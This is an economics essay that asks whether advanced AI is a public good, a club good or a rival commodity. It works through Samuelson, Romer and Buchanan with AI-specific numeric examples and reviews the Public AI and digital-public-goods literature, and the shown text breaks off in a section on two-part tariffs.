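# Is advanced AI a public good, a club good or a rival commodity?

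## Rivalry, excludability and the parts of an AI system

Economists classify goods by whether one person's use leaves less for others (rivalry) and whether people can be kept from using them (excludability). The answers affect who will pay for a good and who gets to use it. Bakers sell bread at a profit without state help, but no firm has made a business of selling national defence to individual households. Advanced AI, meaning the large models that write text and code, answer questions and carry out tasks on a computer, is hard to classify this way. A trained model is a file that anyone who has it can copy without loss, but running the model takes specialised chips that can serve only so many requests at once. People have called AI a public good, a club good and a rival commodity, depending on which of these facts they start from.

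### The four kinds of good

A good is *rival* when one person's use leaves less of it, or a worse version of it, for others. It is *nonrival* when any number of people can use it at once without loss to one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* contrasts a grain of rice, which Sally cannot eat once Bob has eaten it, with Bruckner's Ninth Symphony, which both can enjoy. A good is *excludable* when its owner can keep out non-payers or unapproved users at reasonable cost. Land is excludable, but a streetlight is not, because if Bob pays for one, he cannot stop his neighbor Sally from seeing by it.

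Crossing the two properties gives four kinds of good.

| | Excludable | Not excludable |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival** | Private good: a loaf of bread | Common-pool resource: the fish in the open sea |
| **Nonrival** | Club good: a film in a cinema | Public good: national defence |

Members can share a club good such as a cinema without loss only until it becomes crowded, so "nonrival" in that cell depends on how many people are using the good. A *commodity* is narrower than a private good. It is rival and excludable, and it also comes in standard units that buyers treat as interchangeable whoever supplies them, as millers do with wheat of a given grade. A haircut is a private good but not a commodity, because few people think all barbers are equally good.

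Cole and McGinnis, in *Elinor Ostrom and the Bloomington School of Political Economy*, credit Paul Samuelson with separating private from public goods by both rivalry and excludability in 1954, and James Buchanan with adding club goods in 1965. Vincent and Elinor Ostrom completed the set in 1977 by strictly defining common-pool resources as rival goods from which exclusion is impossible or very costly. Desmarais-Tremblay, in *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the crystallization of the standard rationale for public goods*, gives a different account of the early history. Samuelson defined collective goods by rivalry alone, as goods for which one person's consumption "leads to no subtraction from any other individual's consumption of that good". In 1969, Richard Musgrave became the first to define public goods by both criteria, and the four-way table first appeared in a book he wrote with Peggy Musgrave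 in 1973.

Besides being fair to Musgrave, the correction is useful because rivalry affects how much of a good is worth making and how widely to share it, whereas excludability affects whether anyone can charge for it.

### Samuelson's condition

Samuelson's 1954 paper ran to three pages, and its central step is short. With a private good, the total is the sum of what each person consumes: a hundred loaves means a hundred loaves divided among the eaters. With a public good, each person consumes the total. It follows that the value of one more unit works out differently in the two cases. One more loaf benefits one eater, so production of bread is at the right level when, for every buyer $i$ separately, the marginal benefit of another loaf equals the marginal cost of baking it:

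$$MB_i = MC \quad \text{for each } i.$$

One more unit of a public good benefits all $n$ users at the same time, so their benefits add up:

$$MB_1 + MB_2 + \dots + MB_n = MC.$$

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a radio station that a community either builds or does not. The station costs 150 units of money, and Bob and Sally would each pay up to 100 to have it. If each needed a separate station, neither station would be worth building. But one broadcast reaches both of them, so the combined 200 they would pay exceeds the cost, and they ought to build it.

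Whether they will is another matter. If they split the cost, each comes out 25 ahead. If Bob pays alone, he loses 50 and Sally gains 100. If neither pays, both get zero. Whatever Sally does, Bob does better by keeping his money, and the same holds for her, so the station never goes on air. This is *free riding*: using a good that others paid for, in the expectation that they will provide it anyway. (Musgrave described the problem in a footnote as early as 1939, at a time when other economists still treated people who behaved this way as a pathological case.)

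If the station can encrypt its signal, it can charge Bob and Sally 75 each and cover its cost. But suppose a third listener, Ann, would pay only 40. She goes without, although letting her listen would cost nobody anything. Charging for access to a nonrival good pays for the good, but it also excludes people who could be served at no extra cost. Much of the argument about how to provide AI is about this tradeoff.

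### Ideas behind a fence

The economist Paul Romer put this combination of nonrivalry and excludability at the centre of the theory of economic growth. His *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990) treats rivalry as a purely technological property of a good, while excludability depends on both technology and the legal system. The ability to add is rival because it is tied to a person, who can be in only one place at a time, and teaching a second person costs as much as teaching the first. The design for a new product is nonrival because, although it is expensive to create, it costs almost nothing to copy and every factory in the world can use it at once.

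A companion paper, Romer's *Are Nonconvexities Important for Understanding Growth?* (1990), illustrates the point with cases from the newspapers. Two former Du Pont employees had threatened to reveal how the company made Lycra, and asked for 10 million dollars. Another firm had used illicitly acquired drawings and metallurgical formulas to copy General Electric's turbine blades, which General Electric claimed to have spent more than 200 million dollars designing. Romer observes that "theft" is an odd word here, because General Electric could still use its drawings but had lost control over who else used them. Secrecy, patents and copyright give an owner that control, but the design remains nonrival.

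A little algebra shows why this causes trouble for markets. Let $A$ stand for the nonrival inputs to production, such as designs, and $X$ for the rival ones, such as factories and workers. To double output, a firm need only double $X$, since the second factory can use the same design:

$$F(A, 2X) = 2F(A, X).$$

If the firm doubles its spending on design as well, and the extra design work improves the product at all, output more than doubles. In Romer's illustration, 10,000 hours of engineering yield a 20-megabyte disk drive, and one factory with 100 workers makes 100,000 of them a year. A second factory and another 100 workers double the output with no further engineering. With 20,000 hours of engineering, the firm could have designed a 30-megabyte drive, and the two factories would then produce three times the original amount of storage.

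If competition pushes the price of drives down to the cost of making one more, revenue covers only the factory and the workers, with nothing left for the engineers. A firm that pays for its own designs therefore has to sell above marginal cost, which it can do only if it has some power to keep rivals from getting copies of those designs.

Rivalry and excludability are both matters of degree. Romer's example of a partly nonrival good is the right to swim laps in a pool, where a few more swimmers make little difference at first, but eventually each additional one makes the swimming worse. A parking space at a shopping centre is fully rival but barely excludable in practice, because policing it costs more than the space is worth. Excludability can also change. Radio was once open to anyone with a receiver, but digital broadcasters can now restrict access. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy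 reports a suggestion that government provision can make a good public, because nobody bothers to invent a way to exclude people from something the state gives away.

Hammond recounts in *The Economist as Social Physician* that Stephen Enke objected to Samuelson's definition of a collective good in 1955. Enke argued that highways, hospitals and libraries do not fit it, since each user gets better service when other people stay at home. Samuelson agreed, and replied that private and collective goods were poles, with most of what governments provide lying somewhere in between. An AI service at a busy hour resembles Enke's highway.

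### Taking an AI system apart

"AI" refers to at least four things: the weights, the compute, the running service, and the knowledge of how to make the whole system safe. These may be different kinds of good, just as a fish in a net is a private good while the stock still in the sea is a common-pool resource.

**Weights** are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy can run the model on suitable chips without limiting another holder's use, so weights are as nonrival as Romer's designs. They are excludable as long as the developer keeps them on its own machines. A developer that publishes them for anyone to download, as the makers of *open weights* models do, permanently loses the ability to exclude people because it cannot recall the copies.

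Even then, a downloaded file is useless to a person without the hardware to run it. Tshilidzi Marwala, the rector of the United Nations University, writes in his foreword to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026), by Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, that an openly licensed system can still be out of reach for most people because the data, computing infrastructure and expertise are elsewhere. The report is about "digital public goods", a certification for open software, data and content that meet safeguards and serve development goals. No AI system had received it by mid-2026.

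That is a different test from the economist's, and the two can give different results. A lighthouse is a public good although only people with boats get any use out of it. By the same reasoning, open weights are a public good even in a country with hardly any chips. The chips, like the boats, are private goods that have to be obtained separately.

**Compute** means the chips and the power to run them. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, class it as both rival and excludable, which makes it a private good. It is rival because a chip has finite throughput, so computing power that one party is using is not available to another at the same time. It is excludable because whoever possesses the chip can shut others out, for example by unplugging its network cable or power supply. Most users rent compute from a cloud company, which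 can refuse them.

Unlike computing power, the other two technical inputs to AI, data and algorithms, are hard to restrict once published. An owner can keep them private before then, but afterwards copies spread at almost no cost, and taking down the original does not remove the copies. In the 1970s the United States government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

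Sastry and colleagues also class trained models as easily shared intangible goods. They are right that models are non-rival, but the developers of many leading models do exclude people by keeping the weights private and selling only access. Control over weights is, however, more fragile than control over chips. The owner of a hacked data centre can expel the intruder after noticing the intrusion and recover all the computing power, whereas a developer who discovers that its weights have leaked cannot recover exclusive control of them.

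**The running service** is what most people mean by "using AI". They send a request over the internet and get an answer back. The service combines the weights with the compute. It is excludable because the provider can require an account and payment, and can close the account of anyone it distrusts. How rival it is depends on the load. When chips are idle, another user adds a little to the provider's electricity use and barely affects other users. When every chip is busy, another request makes somebody wait, and the length of the wait depends on how well the provider can process requests together. The service therefore behaves like a club good when demand is low and comes closer to a private good as it fills.

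**Knowledge of how to make AI safe** covers such things as methods for training a model to refuse dangerous requests, or tests that reveal what a model can do before its release. A test that works in one laboratory works just as well in a second, so the knowledge is nonrival, and only secrecy can fence it. Once its discoverers publish, it is in the position of basic science. Romer's distinction between a design and a skill applies here as well. The researchers who know how to run the tests are rival, since an hour they spend on one model is an hour they do not spend on another, and so is the compute the tests take up. Free knowledge can thus go unused for want of people and chips. (Whether safety itself, in the sense of fewer accidents for everyone, is a public good is a separate matter.)

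| Part | Rival? | Excludable? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | No | Yes, while the developer keeps them private; not after publication |
| Compute | Yes | Yes |
| Running service | Hardly, with chips to spare; yes, at full capacity | Yes |
| Safety knowledge | No | Only by secrecy; not after publication |

Excludability in this table depends partly on providers' choices. If a provider let anyone use its model, with no accounts or limits, its service would become a common-pool resource, because nobody would be excluded but users would still compete for scarce chips.

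### Training cost and inference cost

AI's costs reflect the split between nonrival weights and rival compute. *Training* produces the weights by running an enormous number of calculations over a large body of data, and the developer pays for it once per model. *Inference* is running the finished model to answer requests, and the provider pays for it every time. Sastry and colleagues estimated in early 2024 that training a frontier system often cost tens of millions of dollars, and that the compute behind notable models had been doubling about every six months. Running a single copy takes far less compute, perhaps a few dozen chips, but serving the public takes many copies, so total inference can take more compute than training. Some years before the current generation of chatbots, Amazon's cloud business estimated that inference made up 90 per cent of its machine-learning workload. Google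 estimated that inference used 60 per cent of its machine-learning energy from 2019 to 2021.

Write $T$ for the cost of training and $c$ for the cost of answering one request. Answering $n$ requests then costs $T + cn$ in all, or

$$\frac{T}{n} + c$$

for each. Take, purely for illustration, a model that costs 100 million dollars to train and one cent per request to run. Over a billion requests the average cost is 11 cents, ten of which go towards training. Over a hundred billion requests it is 1.1 cents, and training has almost vanished from the sum. The one cent of inference never shrinks by sharing, because each request uses chip time of its own. It may even rise, if the chips are full and the provider has to buy more at short notice.

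Romer's algebra applies directly, with the weights as $A$ and the chips and power as $X$. Doubling the chips and power doubles the number of answers without a second training run. If several firms have equally good weights and compete until the price of a request falls to $c$, they recover the cost of inference but not the training cost $T$.

A trained model is nonrival, but training it uses a lot of rival compute. Chips busy with training cannot answer users' requests. A developer that wants to stay at the frontier also has to pay $T$ again for the next model, so over the years training looks more like a recurring cost than a one-time one.

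AI companies commonly charge by the *token*, a small piece of text, for both a model's input and its output. Sastry and colleagues explain this as a way of accounting for the compute that inference uses. Any part of the price above $c$ is a payment for access to the weights, although charging per token makes the whole price look like that of a commodity. The provider can keep collecting the part above $c$ only while customers cannot get equally good weights elsewhere.

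Whether advanced AI is a public good, a club good or a rival commodity therefore depends on which part of it is meant. People who call it a public good are mainly thinking of the weights and the knowledge of how to build them and make them safe, all of which cost almost nothing to share once they exist. Those who call it a club good are thinking of the running service, which a firm opens to paying members, who can all use it without getting in each other's way until it reaches capacity. Those who call it a rival commodity are thinking of compute and the tokens that providers produce with it and sell by the million. Each position also depends on a forecast. The public-good view is much weaker if developers can keep their best weights secret, and the club-good view is much weaker if the service is nearly always full. The commodity view holds only if buyers find one supplier's tokens about as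 good as another's.

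## The case that AI is a public good

People who call AI a public good argue that because a model's weights cost almost nothing to copy, a price that turns away anyone who would have gained from the model is wasteful. Many also argue that it is only fair for the public to share in these models, because developers made them out of text and research that the public produced. The two claims need separate testing, because a price can be both wasteful and fair.

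### What a price shuts out

How much a price wastes depends on how many people it turns away and how much they would have gained. Take a model that one million people would like to use, and suppose that the most each would pay for a year's access varies evenly from 0 to 200 dollars. Every extra dollar on the price then loses 5,000 subscribers. Serving one person for a year costs 20 dollars in chips and power. At a price of $p$ dollars, the number of subscribers is

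$$q = 5000\,(200 - p).$$

A firm without competitors earns $p - 20$ dollars per subscriber, so its yearly profit before training costs is $(p - 20) \times 5000\,(200 - p)$. Profit is zero at a price of 20 dollars, which only covers the chips, and at 200 dollars, where nobody subscribes. It peaks halfway between, at 110 dollars, where the firm serves 450,000 people and makes 40.5 million dollars.

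At a price of 20 dollars, 900,000 people would subscribe. The extra 450,000 value the model at between 20 and 110 dollars, or 65 on average. After the 20 dollars it costs to serve them, each would gain 45 dollars on average, so the higher price destroys

$$450{,}000 \times 45 = 20.25 \text{ million dollars a year.}$$

That is a quarter of the 81 million dollars a year that the model could yield. Neither the firm nor its customers receive the lost quarter.

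Giving the service away would waste something too, but far less. A further 100,000 people who value it at under 20 dollars would sign up, and each would use chips worth 10 dollars more, on average, than the service is worth to them. The loss is 1 million dollars a year, about a twentieth of what the monopoly price destroys. (The example assumes that everyone uses the same amount. People who pay nothing tend to send more requests, so the true waste from free access would be larger.)

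Real firms also turn away fewer people than this one does. A free basic tier or a student discount brings in people who would not pay 110 dollars, and a rival with an equally good model would push the price down towards 20 dollars. The 40.5 million dollars also goes towards the firm's training costs, which somebody else would have to pay if the price were 20 dollars.

However, the example measures value by what people would pay, so a student who would learn a great deal from the model but can spare only 15 dollars counts as someone who barely wants it. Anyone who cares about who benefits, as well as the total benefit, has a reason to favour free access even where it wastes a little.

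### Knowledge the public supplied

The fairness claim is central to the Public AI movement, a loose coalition that wants governments and other public bodies to build AI as they once built railways and broadcasters. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders seem to have coined the phrase "Public AI" in a 2023 article, and the Public AI Network (2024) turned it into a programme in a white paper, *Public AI: Infrastructure for the Common Good*. The network argues that the algorithms behind today's models came from decades of public research, and that the models were trained on other people's interviews, articles and books, yet a handful of firms control the result. It expects those firms to do what earlier digital platforms did, which was to attract customers with cheap services, lock them in, and then raise prices and reduce quality.

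The white paper calls for universal access, free or at cost; ultimate public control; and funding stable enough that nobody can later restrict access to the system. In the worked example, the at-cost price is 20 dollars.

The fact that AI was built partly from university research and freely obtained text bears more on how much a developer may fairly charge than on whether AI is a public good, because the source of a good's inputs does not determine what kind of good it is. Bookshops charge for a novel even if the novelist learned the craft entirely from library books. Writers whose articles were used in training still have them, since text is nonrival too. Firms usually defend a price above the cost of serving people by saying they have to earn back what they spent on the design. A firm that got its basic algorithms from universities and much of its text for free can use that defence only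 for the part it paid for. That part is large, though, because developers had to pay for their chips.

The stock of public knowledge also needs upkeep. *How we can understand, and react to, the complicated impacts of AI* describes a "paradox of reuse", in which AI systems that reuse material without attribution hurt the places where people collect and correct it, such as the programmers' question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. The paper argues that this eventually hurts AI as well. If that is right, a model can be nonrival for its users while its success reduces the supply of new knowledge that later models would learn from.

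"Public" means several things in this literature. The Public AI Network uses the word for anything that advances the common good, and hopes it can be "vague but exciting". A state railway is public in that sense, yet a seat on the train is rival and excludable. Likewise, a government could run an AI service for everyone without making it a public good in the economist's sense, and a private company can create a public good by publishing a model's weights.

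### Weights without chips

The main objection to calling AI a public good is that most people can do nothing with a set of weights. Supporters of Public AI also raise this objection. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) uses "public good" in the economist's sense and argues that open models, as developers now release them, will not provide one as open-source software has. Most open-source software runs on an ordinary computer, so publishing the code comes close to giving it to everybody. Weights are "inert" unless somebody keeps paying for the chips to run them.

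Much of a model's usefulness comes from post-training, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into a helpful assistant, and developers often keep those methods and data private. When many separate hosts run copies of an open model, user feedback is scattered among them, while a company that runs its own model collects it all in one place.

The supply of open models also depends on a few firms' willingness to publish them. In late May 2025, users of Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, were downloading Meta's Llama 3.1-8B about 6 million times a month. They were downloading Pythia, from the non-profit group EleutherAI, 900,000 times a month, and OLMo 2-7B, another non-commercial model, 29,000 times. Meta can stop publishing models at any time, and the Llama licence lets it revoke permission to use them.

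Tan and colleagues call frontier models "impure public goods" because they need private complements such as chips and energy before anyone can use them. They compare AI to a lighthouse that charges ship owners "light dues", and say AI may end up with a similar arrangement, in which case it will matter a good deal who collects the dues. They think a library is a closer comparison. Its books carry open licences, and any number of people can read them, but the catalogue grows by orders of magnitude until an ordinary reader cannot find a book without hiring a private guide. The books are still true public goods, but access to their contents has become "club-like".

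The comparison is useful because it separates the books from the guide, but it makes the guide sound too much like a club good. When there are too few guides, readers compete for their time, as users compete for busy chips, and the guide is then an ordinary private good.

In the library, if the books are free and many guides compete, readers who need help pay only for the guiding. Likewise, in the worked example, open weights would let any company with chips offer the model, and competition would push the price towards 20 dollars and bring in the 450,000 people whom the monopolist's price excluded. If one company owned all the chips, it could still charge 110 dollars, even though anyone could download the model. The case for public weights therefore holds even when the public good is impure, but the weights' value to ordinary users depends on competition or public provision in the supply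 of computing power, which is not a public good.

Tan and colleagues favor public provision. They want public money for inference and post-training as well as the first training run, access for people outside the large technology companies, and publicly accountable institutions to host the models. They also want private developers to make commitments on openness, safety and community control. Several governments already have public projects of this kind.

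Their paper also answers the objection that public spending is unnecessary because hosting companies already sell cheap access to open models. They say that availability today doesn't guarantee stability, since hosts can shut down and licences can change. That worry applies more to future models than to current ones. If developers stopped publishing, existing open models would still run but would fall steadily behind.

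Tan and colleagues accept that the concern about governments running technology projects badly is valid. They cite GPS, the internet and the Hubble Space Telescope as successes, and suggest giving public money to existing non-profit groups as well as to state bodies. Three successes are little evidence of the failure rate. They also note that companies such as Meta would profit if the public paid for running open models, because cheaper inference makes the products built on those models more valuable. A subsidy meant to support an alternative to the large firms could therefore partly benefit them.

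### A standard for digital public goods

The United Nations has tried to make the idea something officials can check. A UN panel defined "digital public goods" in 2019, and later that year Norway, Sierra Leone, the children's agency UNICEF and the Indian think tank iSPIRT set up the Digital Public Goods Alliance to certify them. The alliance certified Wikipedia in 2025, according to its *2025 DPG Ecosystem Report* (2025).

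The alliance's standard has nine requirements, most of which do not concern rivalry or excludability. A candidate must help advance the Sustainable Development Goals, carry an approved open licence, have a clear owner and proper documentation, and not depend on closed components that lack an open substitute. It must also let users export non-personal data, follow open standards, comply with privacy law and include safeguards against harm.

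In 2025 the alliance adapted the standard to AI and began to accept AI systems. In an assessment commissioned by the Asian Development Bank, Stinckwich and colleagues asked why so few qualified. They held a workshop for 25 people at UN headquarters in June 2025, reviewed the literature, interviewed about twenty experts from governments, UN bodies, companies, universities and civil society, and then surveyed 37 more people in early 2026. They recruited survey respondents by email and through LinkedIn, so the results reflect opinion among people who already work in the field.

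Respondents rated ten possible attributes of an AI digital public good from 1 to 5. Free access without interference by a third party scored highest, at 4.70, and "free of charge" scored lowest, at 4.03. People from countries less ready to adopt AI rated "free of charge" 4.46 on average, compared with 3.79 among the others. With 37 respondents, that gap is only suggestive, but it is what one would expect if price matters most to people with the least money.

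Respondents also tended to treat openness and public benefit as separate, and those who rated one highly did not reliably rate the other highly. One academic told interviewers, "The public good is not the AI. The public good is the SDGs."

Of the ten recommendations, public compute bears most directly on the problem of inert weights. Development banks and donors would help finance it, and it would be used to adapt and run models as well as train them. The list also includes local-language training data, centres where poorer countries can test systems themselves, and a published account of who is responsible when a system causes harm. The most disputed recommendations concern openness. Stinckwich and colleagues would describe openness by degrees, and would let a system built on sensitive data qualify if it offers controlled access to that data.

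In *Navigating Alignment in AI Systems as DPGs*, Gimpel and Mirón Torres (2026) argue on behalf of the Digital Public Goods Alliance's secretariat that a system either is a digital public good or is not. To qualify, it must have open training data as well as open code and weights. They accept that this excludes some useful systems trained on sensitive data. A model trained on patients' records would be one example.

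People disagree about openness because they want it for different purposes. Running a model requires its weights, but checking what went into it, or rebuilding it without the original developer, also requires the training data. The economic definition of a public good doesn't settle this disagreement, since it doesn't depend on whether anyone can inspect the training data.

The Digital Public Goods Alliance's *DPG Registry* lists three AI systems among its 243 goods, and the secretariat is reviewing how the open-data rule should apply to AI. Kazakhstan, which joined the alliance in November 2026, plans to test ways of developing and sharing such systems with the Asian Development Bank and the United Nations University.

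### Scoring how public a model is

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Private or Public*, treat publicness as a quantity and try to measure it. They class large language models as "quasi-public goods" and score each with a Public Goods Index, which averages three components on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$PGI = \tfrac{1}{3}C_q + \tfrac{1}{3}C_E + \tfrac{1}{3}C_X.$$

$C_q$ measures non-rivalry by combining a model's capacity with how heavily people use it. $C_E$ measures non-excludability, which depends on the licence and the price. $C_X$ measures net externalities by weighing a model's benefits to people other than its user, with downloads and academic citations as evidence, against harms such as misuse, bias and environmental damage. The scores cover five model families and use data from 2022 to 2024, so they describe that period.

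| Model | Developer | Non-rivalry | Non-excludability | Net externalities | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Meta | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.767 |
| Qwen | Alibaba | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.633 |
| Claude | Anthropic | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.537 |
| Gemini | Google | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.520 |
| ChatGPT | OpenAI | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.383 |

The two model families with open weights score highest on the index, and Zhang and Zhang conclude that open models have the stronger public-good character. The conclusion is plausible, but the index adds little support for it, mostly because of problems in the non-rivalry column.

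Zhang and Zhang estimate capacity from rate limits, the caps a provider sets on a customer's requests per minute. These caps depend on the customer's plan as well as on how many chips the provider owns. Zhang and Zhang assumed the full score for four of the five families.

The index's measure of crowding is even odder. It counts website visits for closed models and downloads for open ones. Qwen's 40 million downloads earned it 0.00, the score for the heaviest possible load, while Claude's 87.6 million monthly visits earned 0.95. Yet downloading is the clearest case of nonrival use. If Qwen had received the same non-rivalry score as Llama, its index would be 0.867 and it would rank first. Claude and ChatGPT score the same on excludability and nearly the same on externalities, so the index rates ChatGPT as less public almost entirely because it has more visitors.

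Weighting the three criteria equally is also a choice. Zhang and Zhang report that they varied each weight between 0.2 and 0.5 and that the two open families kept the top two places more than 95 per cent of the time. Their own scores make that hard to believe. With weights of 0.5 on non-rivalry, 0.2 on non-excludability and 0.3 on externalities, all within that range, Qwen falls to 0.53, behind Claude at 0.65 and Gemini at 0.61. The non-excludability scores do hold up, because the scoring rules give an open licence 1 and a proprietary one 0.

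They also scored three generations of OpenAI's models, and the index drops from 0.86 for GPT-2 in 2019 to 0.60 for GPT-3 in 2020 and 0.37 for GPT-4 in 2023. The same doubts apply to these figures, but the largest part of the fall comes from the excludability component and matches a real change in access, since OpenAI published the weights of GPT-2 and sold GPT-3 only as a service. The technology had not made GPT-3 harder to copy, and OpenAI could have published its weights too.

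## The case that AI is a club good

When OpenAI stopped publishing its weights and sold access to GPT-3 instead, its customers became something like the members of a swimming club, who split the cost of a pool that none of them could afford alone. People who call AI a club good think this arrangement suits it. Sharing keeps the price down, and because the company can exclude people, it can charge for access and keep its machines from being overloaded.

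### Dues and crowding

James Buchanan published the theory of club goods in 1965 as *An Economic Theory of Clubs*. Essential Scholars (2023), a series of introductions to well-known thinkers, explains it with the example of a swimming pool. People who like to swim, but not enough to pay for their own pool, share one. Most such clubs limit membership to avoid crowding.

Suppose the pool costs $F$ a month however many people use it, and $n$ members split the bill. Each pays $F/n$ in dues. Suppose also that every person in the club costs each member an amount $c$ in lost comfort, so that a club of $n$ people costs each of them $cn$ in crowding. One member then bears

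$$\frac{F}{n} + cn.$$

One more member cuts everybody's dues by about $F/n^2$ and adds $c$ to everybody's crowding. The club should keep growing until the two are equal:

$$\frac{F}{n^2} = c, \quad \text{so} \quad n = \sqrt{\frac{F}{c}}.$$

If $F$ is 1,000,000 dollars a month and $c$ is one cent, the best size is 10,000 members. Each pays 100 dollars in dues and bears 100 dollars in crowding costs.

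| Members | Dues (dollars) | Crowding (dollars) | Total (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 200 | 50 | 250 |
| 8,000 | 125 | 80 | 205 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 12,500 | 80 | 125 | 205 |
| 20,000 | 50 | 200 | 250 |

A club that misses the best size by about a fifth costs each member only 5 dollars more. Dues and crowding are equal in the middle row because, at the best size, the last person to join pays as much in dues as they add in crowding. In a club of 10,000, that person adds a cent of crowding for each of the others, or 100 dollars in all, and pays 100 dollars in dues. In a club of 5,000, a newcomer would add 50 dollars of crowding and pay 200 in dues, so the members gain by letting people in.

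*Retrospectives*, a history of the idea in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, traces clubs to Buchanan's disagreement with Samuelson. Samuelson's condition requires a planner to add up the benefits of every user, but Buchanan did not believe an outside observer could know them. Clubs were his way of letting each person pay an individual price for a shared good. Somebody who joins for 100 dollars shows that membership is worth at least that much to them.

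### Where an AI service fits

A fixed cluster of chips shared by subscribers matches the model exactly. Imagine a firm that rents a cluster for a million dollars a month, loads a model onto it and sells subscriptions. The rent is the same whether the chips are busy or idle. Each new subscriber reduces the share of the rent that the others have to cover and makes them wait a little longer, so $c$ is the value of the time that one subscriber costs another. (Real delays are tiny until the chips are nearly full and then grow quickly, which changes the formula for the best size but not the tradeoff.)

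AI fits the club model less well once the firm can rent more chips. If waiting times depend on the number of members per chip, two clusters with 20,000 members between them leave everyone as well off as one cluster with 10,000. The best number per cluster is still 10,000, but nothing limits the number of clusters. Berglas and Pines (1981), in *Clubs, Local Public Goods and Transportation Models*, identified this special case and concluded that group size is then irrelevant and that the market could supply the good efficiently as a private one.

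They sort goods by the best size of the group that shares them. For a private good that is the smallest group possible, for a club good it is a group much smaller than the community, and for what they call a local public good it is the whole community. The best size can change with circumstances. A swimming pool may be a private good in a rich neighbourhood, a club good in a middle-class one and a local public good in a poor one. A bank with enough work to fill a computing cluster has little reason to share it, while a firm of five accountants has good reason to.

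Training cost breaks the model in the opposite direction, because it does not crowd. Let $T$ be the training cost per month over the model's useful life, and let the firm run $k$ clusters with $n$ members each. One member bears

$$\frac{T}{kn} + \frac{F}{n} + cn.$$

If the training cost $T$ is 20 million dollars, each member's share is 2,000 dollars with one cluster of 10,000 members and 2 dollars with a thousand such clusters. Adding another full cluster always lowers this share and never lengthens anyone's wait. The best membership is therefore everyone who wants the service, which makes the weights a local public good whose community is the whole world. An AI subscription buys both a place in a club, the cluster, and use of the weights, which have no optimal limit on users.

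A club's members may also improve the good they share. Tan and colleagues, in the 2026 version of their paper on public AI, note that when volunteer programmers use commercial coding agents, which are models that write and test software, the agent's maker can record their instructions, corrections and standards for accepting a change, all of which are valuable for training. Work that once went into a common pool now supports what they call "a subsidized club good that looks like a public good". A firm that learns from its users in this way has a reason to admit people who pay less than they cost to serve.

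### How the label reached AI

The economics literature on AI took the term "club good" from *Modelling artificial intelligence in economics* (Gries and Naudé, 2022), a paper about how much work AI would automate. In its model, an AI service starts with general algorithms, which any number of people can use at once and which "may have the characteristics of a club good" if licences keep some people out. Gries and Naudé then combine the algorithms with data and call the combination a club good because data is nonrival too. But nonrivalry does not exclude anyone, so the combination still needs a licence to be a club good.

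The service exists only when specialists fit the algorithms and data to a particular task. Chips are not in the equation, so nothing in this model can become crowded. Gries and Naudé's club good is closest to a set of private weights and very different from Buchanan's swimming pool.

Tan and colleagues cite them when they say that frontier models may be club goods, but their own reason is that model weights are useless without chips. A licence and a shortage of chips are both barriers, but neither creates a best number of members, so Buchanan's argument has to rest on crowding of the machines.

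### Gated release

*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) ranks AI resources by openness, starting with closed proprietary resources, then club goods that members may use on agreed terms, then resources open to all, and finally resources that a community both opens and governs. On this scale, a *gated release*, in which a developer shares a model's weights with approved parties under contract, is a club good. The term also fits a model whose developer keeps the weights private and accepts requests only from vetted users.

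Limiting access to model weights has a different purpose from limiting a swimming club's membership, because weights do not get crowded. A limit benefits the members only if each newcomer harms them in some other way, such as by adding to the risk of a leak. Suppose a developer needs 100 million dollars a year and offers copies of its weights to approved companies. Each company has a one in a thousand chance of leaking its copy each year, and a leak would cost every member 10 million dollars in lost advantage. Each additional member then costs every other member 10,000 dollars a year in expected losses. With $F$ at 100 million and $c$ at 10,000, the best size is 100 companies, each paying a million dollars a year and bearing about a million in expected losses.

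Buchanan's formula therefore works for gated release if risk replaces crowding, but it counts only the members' losses. If a leak would also harm people outside the club, 100 companies is too many. If most of the excluded companies would have used the model safely, the formula ignores the benefits lost by turning them away. Buchanan's members owned their facility and chose its size together, whereas in a gated release the developer usually decides whom to admit.

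### Fees for joining and fees for use

A club can charge for joining, for each visit or for both. A fixed fee plus a price per unit is called a *two-part tariff*. Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin (2025) show in *The Economics of Large Language Models* that a monopolist selling a language model earns the most profit by offering a menu of these tariffs.

The seller cannot see whether a customer wants the AI model for a few tasks that matter a great deal or for thousands that hardly matter. In Bergemann and colleagues' economic model, more tokens make each answer more accurate, but with diminishing returns. They show that if those returns take a standard mathematical form called Cobb-Douglas, a single number, $\theta$, sums up everything the seller needs to know about a customer. In their worked example, a customer with a quarter as many tasks as another, each worth twice as much, has the same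 $\theta$ and buys the same plan.

The seller offers a range of plans, each with a fixed fee and a price per token. The token price is the cost of processing multiplied by a markup,

$$m(\theta) = \frac{\theta}{\theta - \dfrac{1 - G(\theta)}{g(\theta)}},$$

where $G(\theta)$ is the share of customers with a smaller appetite than $\theta$ and $g(\theta)$ measures how many have just that appetite. The fraction in the denominator reflects a side effect. When the seller makes a plan more attractive to one kind of customer, it must also leave a better deal for everyone with a larger appetite, since they could switch to that plan. Nobody has a larger appetite than the heaviest user, so for that customer the fraction is zero, the markup is 1 and tokens sell at cost.

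Their example, rescaled so that a million tokens cost the firm 1 dollar to process, gives a continuous range of plans that includes these three:

| Plan | Fixed fee (dollars) | Price per million tokens (dollars) | Tokens its buyer uses | Total paid (dollars) | Average per million (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light ($\theta = 1/2$) | 0.67 | 2.00 | 0.5 million | 1.67 | 3.33 |
| Middle ($\theta = 2/3$) | 1.33 | 1.33 | 2 million | 4.00 | 2.00 |
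| Heavy ($\theta = 1$) | 5.67 | 1.00 | 47 million | 52.67 | 1.12 |

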